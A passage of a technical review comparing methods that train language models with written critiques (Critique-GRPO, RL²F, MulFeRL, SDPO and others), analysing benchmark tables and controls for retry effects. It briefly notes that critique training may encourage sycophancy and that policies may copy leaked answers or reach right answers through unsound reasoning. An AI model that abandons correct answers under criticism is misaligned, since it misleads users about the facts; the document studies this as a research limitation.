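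This leakage could inflate the critiques' success rate. The condition that supplied only the answer is evidence against that, but doesn't rule it out. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, that condition rescued no more questions than "incorrect" did, and it should have rescued nearly all of them if the policy copied any answer it saw. A policy may be more willing, though, to adopt an answer that comes at the end of a long explanation. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put complete expert solutions into the critiques, and the models tended to reply with a short conclusion and the right answer instead of working through the steps. Both of the critiques they print in full state the answer, but they don't report how many others do. A comparison with critiques that withhold the answer would show how often the policy repaired its solution rather than copied the answer.

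### How much of the advantage survives training

Zhang and colleagues then trained models with each kind of feedback and measured single-attempt accuracy on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. The best run without feedback in the prompt used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes two sources of bias. The table also gives averages without AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, because they have only 40 and 30 questions respectively.

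| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, all eight | Qwen2.5-7B, six larger | Qwen3-8B, all eight | Qwen3-8B, six larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.04 | 34.7 | 53.23 | 53.1 |
| Best reward-only run | 42.66 | 48.0 | 64.46 | 63.3 |
| Verdict in the prompt | 44.62 | 48.1 | 66.03 | 63.3 |
| Verdict and answer in the prompt | 45.30 | 48.3 | 66.29 | 64.4 |
| Critique in the prompt | 47.08 | 49.0 | 68.26 | 65.0 |

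On Qwen2.5-7B, critiques beat bare verdicts by 48 points at rescuing failed questions, but by only about 2.5 points after training. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because training uses revisions only on questions where every answer failed, includes one revision in a group of eight, and then tests the policy on new questions without feedback. Still, the gain after training is small given that, at the rates in the rescue experiment, critiques would yield a correct revision for about 16% of all training questions and bare verdicts for about 2%.

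On the six larger benchmarks, the critique condition still comes out ahead, but its lead falls to 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B. Putting a verdict in the prompt brings almost no gain over training on rewards alone on these benchmarks. Nearly all of the verdict's apparent two-point gain on Qwen2.5-7B comes from six extra correct answers on AMC 2023. Zhang and colleagues report that their differences are statistically significant, but a few questions have a large effect on their averages.

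An ablation, in which the researchers added the components of the method one at a time, credits the language feedback with little of the total:

| Component added | Average on Qwen2.5-7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.18 | |
| No penalty for drifting from the reference model | 42.66 | 1.5 |
| One randomly chosen revision after a critique | 43.26 | 0.6 |
| Preference for correct revisions | 43.95 | 0.7 |
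| Policy shaping | 47.08 | 3.1 |

The order in which the researchers added the components affects how much each one seems to contribute. The measured gain from policy shaping was five times the gain from the critiques, but shaping acts on the revisions, and few of those would be correct without useful feedback. The small benchmarks also distort these figures. AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 account for 2.6 of the 3.1 points for shaping, and accuracy on the other six benchmarks fell by 1.3 points when the researchers added the randomly chosen revisions. Comparing the critique and verdict runs is a better way to estimate what the explanation adds, because both use the full method and differ only in the feedback.

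GPT-4o, a stronger model, may have passed on some of its own ability through its critiques. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B critique its own answers with the reference answer in view. It averaged 68.13, almost the same as the 68.26 it reached with GPT-4o's critiques, and it averaged 65.0 on the six larger benchmarks with either critic. This policy therefore did not need a stronger critic. Other critics also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 46.79 with critiques from Llama 3.1 405B and 47.98 with critiques from DeepCritic, a model with only seven billion parameters that other researchers had trained to write critiques.

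The reference answer may matter more than the size of the critic. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers without the reference, and the conclusions of those critiques also set the reward, the average fell to 66.09. That is still above the 64.46 of the best run that used true verdicts as rewards, so self-critique was useful even with no outside check.

Longer critiques did not help. Critiques of about 683 tokens led to an average score of 47.08, compared with 46.00 for more detailed ones of about 2,079 tokens. The content of the critiques did matter. When the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critics' conclusions, training became unstable and performance declined.

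Three further runs test other parts of the method:

- **Training in two stages.** Running GRPO first and then imitating correct revisions of the remaining failures gave Qwen2.5-7B an average of 43.15, well below the 47.08 from doing both together.
- **Revisions by a weaker model.** Qwen3-8B reached 65.55 when Qwen3-8B-Base wrote the revisions, working from the verdict and the answer. It reached 66.29 when it wrote its own revisions from the same feedback.
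- **A larger policy.** Qwen3-32B averaged 77.60 with critiques and 73.68 with plain GRPO.

The extra computing time was modest, at 245 GPU-hours against 240 for plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

### A critic that must not reveal the answer

Klissarov and colleagues at Google DeepMind use critiques to teach the policy to use feedback well, whereas Critique-GRPO uses them to find better first answers. Their method, RL²F, trains and tests the policy in conversations with a critic.

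Klissarov and colleagues argue that access to the reference solution or test results is enough to make a model a good critic, so the same base model can write both the answers and the critiques. Checking an answer against a solution is easier than finding the solution, and the results with Qwen3-8B as its own critic also support their argument.

Because the critic knows the solution, its critiques could reveal it. Klissarov and colleagues checked for this by searching the critiques for the answer and by asking a language model whether a critique had revealed it. The checks flagged an average of 0.3% of cases. They ran these checks while testing existing Gemini and GPT models, before the training experiments, so the result does not directly cover the critiques used in training. It also would not count cases where the critic guides the policy most of the way to the final answer without revealing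 it, for instance by telling it which term of an equation to cancel.

Those first tests also showed that strong models of the time made limited use of critiques. Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 still failed many questions after several rounds of feedback on four sets of hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Larger Gemini models generally did better than smaller ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started with almost the same accuracy on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems, but GPT-5 improved more over the conversation.

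The first training experiment used competition problems from the Omni-MATH dataset and Gemma 3 12B, an open model that does not write out separate reasoning before it answers. The researchers compared RL²F, which trains with critiques, with supervised training on solutions and ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning. All three brought similar improvements on the first attempt, but the RL²F model's lead over the others grew as the conversation went on. RL²F training on mathematics also raised accuracy on later attempts at programming problems, where the critic worked from test results, while single-attempt training on mathematics barely helped.

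The second experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason before answering, and a private set of harder mathematics questions. After training, its accuracy on HardMath2 over several rounds of critiques nearly matched that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also made better use of critiques in subjects outside its training:

| Test, with critiques | Before training | Single-attempt training | RL²F |
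|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, abstract visual puzzles | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini, puzzles about unfamiliar languages | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain was about seven points, and most of it came from the language puzzles.

Klissarov and colleagues also ran the model on ten interactive tasks that had no critic, such as Wordle, poker and solving a maze. RL²F beat both the original model and single-attempt training on seven of them, with an average gain of nearly five points. The largest gain was 19 points, on a task of sorting words into related groups. Performance on a code-editing task fell from 21.3% to 18.7%. The model seems to have learned something broader than how to use critiques, perhaps a readiness to change course when it gets new information.

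The printed conversations fit this interpretation. In one, the original Gemini 2.5 Flash assumes that a solution shrinks toward zero, and the critic identifies this as the likely mistake. The model reasons about the objection but repeats its answer exactly. After a second, more detailed critique, it repeats the answer without any reasoning. The trained model starts with the same wrong answer but tries a different approach after each critique and solves the problem on its third attempt.

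RL²F lacks a baseline trained over several attempts with only pass/fail verdicts. Both of its comparison methods train on single answers, so only the model trained with critiques had read explanations and practiced trying again after a failure. Liu and colleagues found that practice with "try again" as the only feedback reduced repetition and improved results outside mathematics. Some of the gains from RL²F, including those on tasks without a critic, could also come from practice at retrying. A training run that replaced each critique with "incorrect" and kept everything else the same would separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the practice.

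The training may also teach the policy to change its answer too readily when criticized. The critic gives feedback only after a wrong answer, so the policy never encounters a case in training where it should keep its answer. Klissarov and colleagues say their method may encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, and leave the question for later research.

In a final experiment, Klissarov and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critic's messages without seeing the reference solution. At test time the model critiqued and revised its own answers, and it did better than it had with a critic that knew the solution. This result is hard to explain if the critic's feedback is valuable because the critic knows the solution. They suggest that learning to predict good critiques gave the model an internal evaluator.

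### Critiques only where every answer fails

Like Critique-GRPO, *MulFeRL* addresses groups in which every answer fails, but it handles them differently. The policy writes eight answers. If some pass and some fail, ordinary GRPO applies without the critic. If all eight fail, the critic reads them together and writes one critique for the whole group, with the main mistake under the heading "Issue" and a plan for fixing it under "Fix steps". The policy then writes eight new answers with this critique inserted at the start of its reasoning. It can go through this process up to twice for each question.

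If a critique is so good that all eight new answers pass, GRPO again has nothing to compare. *MulFeRL* therefore pairs the successful answers with the failures from the previous round and trains the policy to favor the successes. Without this step, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 78.7% to 76.1%.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.26 on the same eight benchmarks, compared with 39.58 when trained with GRPO. The researchers also ran Critique-GRPO, which averaged 42.83, 2.8 points above Dr. GRPO. The corresponding lead in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments was 4.4 points, so a second group also found an advantage for Critique-GRPO, but a smaller one.

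*MulFeRL* also provides a less encouraging test of different critics. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, plain GRPO averaged 61.24. The results with critiques depended on who wrote them:

| Critic | Critique-GRPO | *MulFeRL* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.18 | 61.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own starting model | 61.35 | 65.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.12 | 66.84 |
| GPT-4o | 63.65 | 68.36 |

With the weakest critic, Critique-GRPO did worse than training without critiques, and *MulFeRL* gained almost nothing. Self-critique did not help Critique-GRPO here either, although it worked well for Zhang and colleagues. One possible reason is that their critic was given the reference answer, while the critic in *MulFeRL*, according to its method section, receives only the question, the attempts and their pass/fail marks. The policies also differ, so the comparison can't show whether the reference answer explains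 the different results.

Removing the extra rounds lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.9 points, the largest drop of any ablation in the paper. But this ablation removed both the extra attempts and the critiques, and no run had the policy generate eight new answers after being told only "incorrect".

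## Training on critiques so that the first answer improves

A policy can become good at using critiques and still answer no better without one. Song and colleagues measured the gap between these two skills and proposed two training methods that use critiques to improve the first answer. Hübotter and colleagues developed a third method, in which the policy doesn't write a revision.

### Using a critique without absorbing it

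Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO in two ways. In one, the model made a single attempt at each question. In the other, it received a critique if its first attempt failed and then tried again, with a reward for each attempt. Their tests included three puzzles. In Knights and Knaves, the solver uses statements from five people to work out which of them always tell the truth and which always lie. In Shortest Path, the solver finds a route through a small grid with obstacles. In Binary Matrix, the solver finds how far each cell in a grid of zeros and ones is from the nearest zero.

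| Test | Single-attempt training, first answer | Two-attempt training, first answer | Two-attempt training, after a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.6% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 69.2% |

On Knights and Knaves, the two-attempt policy's accuracy rose by 28 points after a critique, but its first answers were no better than those of the policy trained without critiques. The two policies' first answers differed by two points, which means little with only 200 test puzzles. Shortest Path and MATH-500 show the same pattern. On Binary Matrix, however, practice with critiques greatly improved the first answer too. The untrained model solved only 0.1% of these puzzles, so single-attempt training had very few successes to learn from.

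The pattern follows from what the training rewards. GRPO makes a successful revision more likely after a prompt that contains the question, the failed answer and the critique. The same weights produce the first answer, so it may improve as a side effect, but that update does not directly optimize it. The objective also provides little incentive for a correct first answer, because it adds up the rewards from both attempts and the episode ends at the first right answer. Success on either attempt therefore earns 1 unless training discounts the second reward. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by halving the reward with each turn.

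### Treating the revision as a first answer

The first remedy is self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. In self-distillation, a model imitates itself as it behaves with extra information in its prompt, which here is the critique. The policy writes a revision y₁ with the critique in view, and training then raises or lowers the probability of that revision as a reply to the original question x₀ alone. For a group of N episodes on one question, the update follows

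(1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(y₁ᵢ | x₀),

where π is the policy and ∇ log π(y₁ᵢ | x₀) is the direction in which the weights must move to make revision i more likely without the critique. The advantage is

Aᵢ = R(x₀, y₁ᵢ) − average reward of the N first answers.

Critique-GRPO also trains on revisions as if they were first answers, but it compares them within a mixed group.

Song and colleagues compare each revision with the average first answer. The usual baseline, the average revision, would leave the policy with less to learn as better critiques made the revisions uniformly right. Suppose eight first answers all fail and their eight revisions all pass. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1 over the average first answer, but 1 − 1 = 0 over the average revision, which would teach the policy nothing. With the first-answer baseline, the advantage of a successful revision shrinks only as the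 first answers improve. When 75% of them are right, it is +0.25.

A second difficulty is that the revisions come from the wrong distribution. The policy wrote them with a critique in the prompt, and it might almost never write them without one. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each update by

π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁),

where x₁ is the prompt with the critique. This makes the expected update exactly right for single-attempt accuracy. But the ratio is a product over all the tokens in the revision, and small differences multiply. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged about 142, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10⁶². A few revisions would dominate the whole update. Song and colleagues therefore leave the weights out and accept a biased update in return for a stable one. Versions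 that kept the weights but capped them trained less stably and did worse. So did simply imitating the correct revisions, which ignores the failed ones.

The revision also has to read like a first answer. The prompt for the second attempt therefore includes an instruction to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the earlier attempt nor the critique. Without this instruction, training could teach the policy to apologize for mistakes in an attempt it hadn't made.

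### Learning to predict the critique

The second remedy, feedback modeling, trains the policy to write the critique itself. Given the question and its own first answer, the policy learns to predict the critic's text token by token. The objective becomes

reward from both attempts − λ × [−log π(c₀ | x₀, y₀)],

where c₀ is the critique and λ sets the weight of the added term, 0.2 in these experiments. In the median exercise, the policy would learn to follow the faulty function with the observation that it returns the wrong value for lists of even length. The added term does not train the policy to write the corrected function.

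Song and colleagues partly explain why learning to predict critiques should improve a model's answers. A policy that learns only from rewards and succeeds with probability ε needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate reliably even one component of the direction in which to move its weights. At the untrained model's success rate of 0.1% on Binary Matrix, that means about a thousand attempts. A critique gives the model something to learn from after every failure. Their analysis shows that, under certain assumptions, predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rewards alone would barely affect early in training. The analysis covers only this early stage, when the policy's answers have hardly changed, and does not prove that rewards increase.

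A policy trained this way can also critique its own answers when no critic is available. On Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, repeated self-critique and revision raised its accuracy further, though the gains leveled off after a few rounds. In mathematics, training the self-critiques only through the reward for the resulting revision did not produce this improvement.

### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

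Both methods more than doubled the accuracy of first answers on Knights and Knaves, to 80.2% with self-distillation and 88.0% with feedback modeling. Each cell below lists accuracy on the first answer, then accuracy after a critique. The MATH-500 rows differ in the problems used for training.

| Test | Two-attempt GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 35.2% → 63.6% | 80.2% → 89.6% | 88.0% → 91.0% |
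| Shortest Path | 38.4% → 83.6% | 83.0% → 89.2% | 90.5% → 97.6% |
| MATH-500, trained on DAPO | 52.3% → 69.2% | 54.8% → 72.5% | 56.7% → 77.1% |
| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath | 57.8% → 74.1% | 59.8% → 76.5% | 63.6% → 79.3% |

Feedback modeling shrank the benefit of a critique on Knights and Knaves from 28 points to 3, because the policy had already learned most of what it could learn from a critique. In mathematics, first answers improved by only 2 to 6 points over two-attempt GRPO, and a critique still added 16 to 20 points. A program generates all the Knights and Knaves puzzles from one template, so a method that solves one puzzle will work on the rest. A critique of an answer to a competition problem may concern a trick that the next problem doesn't need. Song and colleagues likewise attribute the larger gains to a closer match between training and test questions.

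Self-distillation did best on creative writing. On LitBench, a set of story-writing prompts, a judge gave it 8.80 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for single-attempt GRPO. Much of this gain may come from learning the judge's preferences, which a prompt could state, because a method that rewrites the prompt without changing the weights reached 8.25. On WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing, the rewritten prompt scored below the untrained model, while self-distillation still scored highest, at 6.71.

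### What the critic contributed

The critic in these experiments was Qwen3-235B, which has about thirty times as many parameters as the policy. Its prompt contained the question and the policy's answer but no reference solution, so it had to work out what was wrong without one. Song and colleagues print three critiques, two of which reveal the answer. One lists every cell on the route through a Shortest Path grid, and the other gives the correct sum where the policy had added two numbers wrongly.

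Leakage cannot directly inflate the first-answer scores, because the policy generates those answers without critiques. But when a critique contains the solution, training on the revision comes close to training on a solution by the larger model. No experiment trained the policy on the larger model's own solutions, so the results do not show how much it matters that the feedback is a critique rather than a solution. They do show that critiques can help where rewards alone did not. On Shortest Path, single-attempt GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle, while critiques led the policy to try actual routes.

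A revision can also give the right answer without sound reasoning. In a printed Knights and Knaves example, the critique is that the policy assumed without proof that one speaker was truthful, and that it should test assumptions for contradictions. The revision restates the puzzle, announces a contradiction test without carrying one out, and correctly names the two truth-tellers and three liars. None of its fourteen steps derives that answer. Self-distillation would still give every step a positive advantage, because the reward depends only on the final line.

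To isolate what the explanation adds, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". They tested this with two-attempt GRPO and with self-distillation, on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics. The full critiques did better with both methods, before and after revision, except that under two-attempt GRPO the first answers on Knights and Knaves were about equally good with either kind of feedback. This fits the diagnosis that ordinary two-attempt training passes little from the revision to the first answer, so the fuller feedback can help first answers on these puzzles only if the training method carries its benefit over. The comparison does not separate the effect of the critic's diagnosis of the error from that of any solution it supplied, since the one-sentence version removes both.

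### Scoring the original answer again

Self-distillation in the form used by Song and colleagues needs a successful revision before it has anything good to reinforce. Hübotter and colleagues avoid this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which the policy goes back over its original answer with the feedback in the prompt. It does not generate a new answer. It only recalculates how likely each token would have been had the feedback been there from the start, and the change becomes that token's advantage:

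Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)].

Here x is the question, f the feedback, yₜ the token at position t, and y₍<t₎ the text before it. The advantage is positive for a token that the feedback makes more likely, negative for one it makes less likely, and zero for one it does not affect.

In their example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The policy writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after `range(1, n` the policy originally gave a plus sign a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and that the feedback reverses these probabilities. The plus sign then has an advantage of log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 and the bracket has +2.2, even though the policy did not write the bracket. The earlier tokens have advantages near zero because the feedback gives no reason to change them. GRPO would penalize every token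 in the function equally.

SDPO compares the two sets of probabilities over the 100 most likely tokens at each position. The feedback-conditioned model serves as the teacher. It shares its weights with the policy, so it changes during training, which can make training unstable. When the teacher was always an exact copy of the current policy, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached about 50% with a teacher that slowly followed the policy, and 48.8% with one that kept its original weights.

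The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The feedback contained error messages and failed tests, along with a correct program if the policy had written one in the same group. SDPO ended at 48.8% and GRPO at 41.2%, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The final evaluation reused the training problems with more unit tests, so the scores measure how well each method learned to solve those problems. SDPO also scored higher on science questions and tool use, averaging 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%. Those experiments tested the models on held-out questions, and the only feedback during training was a correct answer from the same group.

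SDPO can learn from feedback even when the policy cannot yet use it to write a correct revision. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine very hard programming problems, on which the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts, and trained on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept adding feedback to the prompt. Across these problems and a larger, somewhat easier set, the model's initial accuracy with feedback in the prompt was exactly zero on 78% of the problems, so a method that learns only from successful revisions would at first have had nothing to learn from there.

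### Richer information or finer credit

Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses information that a pass/fail reward leaves out and gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it received the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the extra information helps even without per-token advantages. Part of the gain over GRPO may come from questions where every attempt fails, because SDPO still has a training signal there while GRPO's advantages are zero.

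They also varied what the feedback contained. The first column of numbers gives the model's accuracy before any training, when it writes new answers with the feedback in its prompt. The second gives the policy's accuracy without feedback after 60 training steps.

| Feedback | With feedback, before training | Without feedback, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The policy's own correct solution, if it found one | 42.4% | 42.6% |
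| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

A correct solution from the same group adds no outside information, because GRPO also uses the pass/fail result for each of the policy's answers. With only this feedback, SDPO reached 42.6%, close to the 41.2% that GRPO reached after 80 steps. Finer credit therefore seems to add little on this benchmark when the information is the same. Error output alone did no better than GRPO. The large gain came from combining correct solutions with error output, perhaps because a correct solution exists only if some attempt in the group succeeded, while error output is available for any failed program.

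Adding error output to feedback that already contained a correct solution barely changed the model's accuracy with feedback before training, but raised the trained policy's accuracy by almost six points. A model's accuracy with feedback in its prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much it will learn from that feedback. Including the original attempt in the prompt made results worse. The model tended to repeat the attempt, and produced the same test output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the prompt left it out. These runs show the value of error output and worked solutions, but none of them used a written critique.

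The method also depends on the model understanding the feedback. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO, and with the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, it did only slightly better. A weak model's probabilities may shift for reasons that have little to do with the error, and SDPO turns every such shift into credit or blame. A mixture of the two methods offers some protection:

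A = λ × A(GRPO) + (1 − λ) × A(SDPO).

With λ = 0.9, the mixture clearly beat SDPO on the 0.6-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse on the 8-billion-parameter one. A true pass/fail reward can stabilize a model that uses feedback poorly, but it seems to slightly hinder one that uses it well.

### Credit for phrases that fit any problem

A token may become more likely after feedback without having helped to solve the problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, examine what SDPO's advantages measure. They show that, if the model's predictions with and without feedback fit together as parts of one consistent probability distribution, the advantages of the tokens in an answer add up to

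log [P(feedback | question, answer) / P(feedback | question)].

This sum measures how much the answer helps predict the feedback. Sound reasoning about the problem can raise it, but so can stock phrases that often accompany that kind of feedback. In one example, a programming answer received almost as much credit for `import` and "To solve this problem efficiently" as for its choice of algorithm.

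Their correction, called CREDIT, checks whether a token would also fit a different problem. It keeps the answer and the feedback, swaps in another question from the same batch, and recalculates the token's probability. The corrected advantage is

Aₜ − λ log π(yₜ | another question, f, y₍<t₎).

Suppose feedback raises the probability of "import" from 0.6 to 0.9 and that of "swap", a key operation in this problem, from 0.4 to 0.6. Both tokens have an SDPO advantage of 0.41. If "import" has a probability of 0.9 under another question but "swap" has a probability of 0.001, the corrected advantages with λ = 0.1 are about 0.42 and 1.10. The correction mainly gives extra credit to tokens that are unlikely under other questions.

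On LiveCodeBench v6, CREDIT reached 49.8% accuracy and SDPO 48.1%, a difference of about two problems out of 131. CREDIT also raised the average on science and tool use from 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% with OLMo-3-7B. More than four-fifths of the OLMo gain came from biology and tool use, where each score is uncertain by 10 points or more in either direction. In tool use, SDPO scored 61.5%, GRPO 64.4%, and CREDIT 67.4%.

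The correction worked best with λ between 0.05 and 0.1, and larger values did steadily worse. Shen and colleagues found that too large a λ weakened the problem-specific signal the correction was meant to isolate. The worked example suggests one reason to keep λ small, since λ = 1 would give "swap" a bonus of 6.9, far more than the 0.41 that reflects the feedback. Generic credit appears to be a real flaw in SDPO, but this method can remove only a little of it before performance suffers.

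### Steps toward a better teacher that make the policy worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, raise two objections that apply even if the feedback is useful. The first is that a small step toward a better teacher can lower the policy's reward. SDPO's basic objective weights each possible output by the logarithm of a probability ratio, so an output to which the teacher gives a very low probability can dominate the update even if other outputs are worse.

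They prove this with a choice among three answers: an excellent one with reward 1, a mediocre one with reward 0.5 and a bad one with reward 0. The numbers below illustrate the argument. The teacher is again the policy with feedback in its prompt, and both steps are the same size.

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.450 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.505 |
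| Policy after a step with SDPO's basic objective | 14% | 59% | 27% | 0.436 |
| Policy after a step straight toward the teacher | 14% | 63% | 23% | 0.456 |

The policy is seventy times as likely as the teacher to give the mediocre answer, so the SDPO step sharply lowers that answer's probability. More of the freed probability goes to the bad answer than to the excellent one, because the bad answer started out twice as likely. With a fixed teacher, further steps would eventually bring this policy to the teacher's higher reward, so the drop in reward would be temporary. However, SDPO's teacher changes during training, and the proof does not guarantee that each step helps. In practice, Hübotter and colleagues use a symmetric measure of the difference between policy and teacher for stability, but Agrawal and colleagues show that this does not guarantee that each step helps either.

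Their second objection concerns decisions whose consequences appear later. An unsuitable data structure in a program's first line may cause problems fifty lines later. SDPO's update treats the text before each token as fixed. If the feedback does not change the probability of the early choice, the update does not penalize that choice, even if it causes all the later disagreement between policy and teacher. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this kind of update leaves the policy at an average reward of 1/3, while one that passes later disagreement back to the first choice reaches 2/5. A capable teacher may often avoid the problem, since it is given the feedback before the first token and can favor a different start.

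Their alternative, DistIL, moves the policy directly toward the teacher's probabilities and adds a term for later disagreement. On LiveCodeBench v6 it scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO, so its gain over SDPO was much smaller than SDPO's gain over GRPO. On held-out science questions, DistIL averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO, and 71.9% with OLMo-3-7B, compared with 68.8%. DistIL changes both parts of the method at once, so these comparisons do not show which objection matters more. Hübotter and colleagues had already tried adding the term for later disagreement to SDPO and found no measurable gain, which suggests that the change of objective may account for more of the improvement.

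## Does the text of the feedback help, or only the second try?

Most of these training methods assume that a critique helps the model write a better second answer. A correct answer after a critique does not prove this, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of solving it at least once in five more independent attempts. If five rounds of critiques lead to correct answers on 41% of such problems, that is no evidence that the critiques helped. The second answer could also improve because the model gets more computation, or because being asked to revise suggests that the first answer was wrong.

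Feedback can appear to help or hurt depending on what it is compared with. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. The model solved 56.6% at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight retries with the failed program and its test output in the prompt, a difference of 12.2 points. When it retried from the original question alone, it reached 74.9%, which is 6.1 points higher than with the feedback.

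### Controls for a second try

Researchers use several controls to separate the effect of the text from everything else that comes with another attempt:

| Control | What the model receives before it tries again | What the control accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh resampling | The original question only | Luck |
| Generic retry | Its failed answer and a request to revise, or a statement that the answer is wrong | Luck, extra computation and the news of failure |
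| Shuffled feedback | Its failed answer and feedback on a different failure | The same, plus any advice that would suit many failures |
| Self-written feedback | Its failed answer and a critique it wrote itself | The same as a generic retry, plus the effort of writing a diagnosis |

A generic retry can do worse than fresh resampling, because a model that sees its failed answer may repeat it. Shuffled feedback from another attempt at the same task may still contain useful advice, so feedback from an unrelated problem, which should contain almost none, is a stronger control. *RefineBench* (2025) adds a setting in which the feedback covers only some of an answer's faults, so the model has to find the rest. The verdict-only training runs by Zhang and colleagues and by Song and colleagues build generic retries into training.

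### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

Cupiał and colleagues compared feedback with generic retries for thirteen open models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. A student model attempted each problem up to ten times. After each failure, a teacher model, instructed not to reveal the answer, wrote feedback. Every model played both roles with every other model and with itself. The tasks were mathematics (Omni-MATH), programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (Linguini) and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI). In the control condition, the student was told only to revise and correct its previous solution.

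The table gives the average share of problems that students solved at the first attempt and within ten attempts:

| Task | First attempt | Ten attempts, no feedback text | Self-feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 23.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces | 33.2% | 52.8% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 68.7% |
| Linguini | 3.7% | 12.0% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
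| ARC-AGI | 10.1% | 18.2% | 26.9% | 27.8% | 33.2% |

Retrying without any feedback text produced roughly half of the gain students made with their best teachers. But being asked to retry is close to receiving a fail verdict, because the loop continues only after a failure and the request for a "corrected" solution implies that the last one was wrong. The difference on Omni-MATH between 43.9% without feedback text and 60.5% with it therefore measures roughly what an explanation adds to a verdict.

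That difference is somewhat inflated, because picking each student's best teacher from the same results favors lucky scores. The average teacher is a fairer comparison and still beat the generic retry by about eight points on Omni-MATH. On the same task, each student's best and worst teachers were 15.8 points apart on average, so the worst teacher was about as good as no feedback text.

The effect of self-feedback varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.4% with a generic retry and 62.9% with its own feedback, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 67.8% and 61.5%. All four Qwen3.5 models did better with self-feedback, both GPT-OSS models did worse, and none of the three Llama models improved. Model strength alone doesn't explain this pattern, since GPT-OSS-120B had the highest first-attempt accuracy.

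Part of the apparent gain from self-feedback on ARC-AGI is not due to feedback. On its first attempt, before any feedback, Gemma4-31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles in the retry run and 53.3% in the self-feedback run. Excluding this model, the advantage of self-feedback falls from 8.7 points to about 5. On ARC-AGI and Codeforces, the teacher also sees a report from the verifier, so even self-feedback can pass on outside information.

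Cupiał and colleagues also found that the student mattered more than the teacher. Depending on the task, the choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains between student-teacher pairs, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. They conclude that gains are limited mainly by the student's ability to act on feedback.

But their measure of gain is the whole rise from the first attempt to the tenth, including what the student would have gained just by retrying. The gain from retrying alone varies widely. On Omni-MATH, generic retries added 49.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 7.4 for the smallest Llama model. On Codeforces, without any feedback text, Gemma4-31B rose from 57% to 84% and GPT-OSS-120B from 68% to 78%. The large share of the variation attributed to the student may therefore partly reflect skill at retrying.

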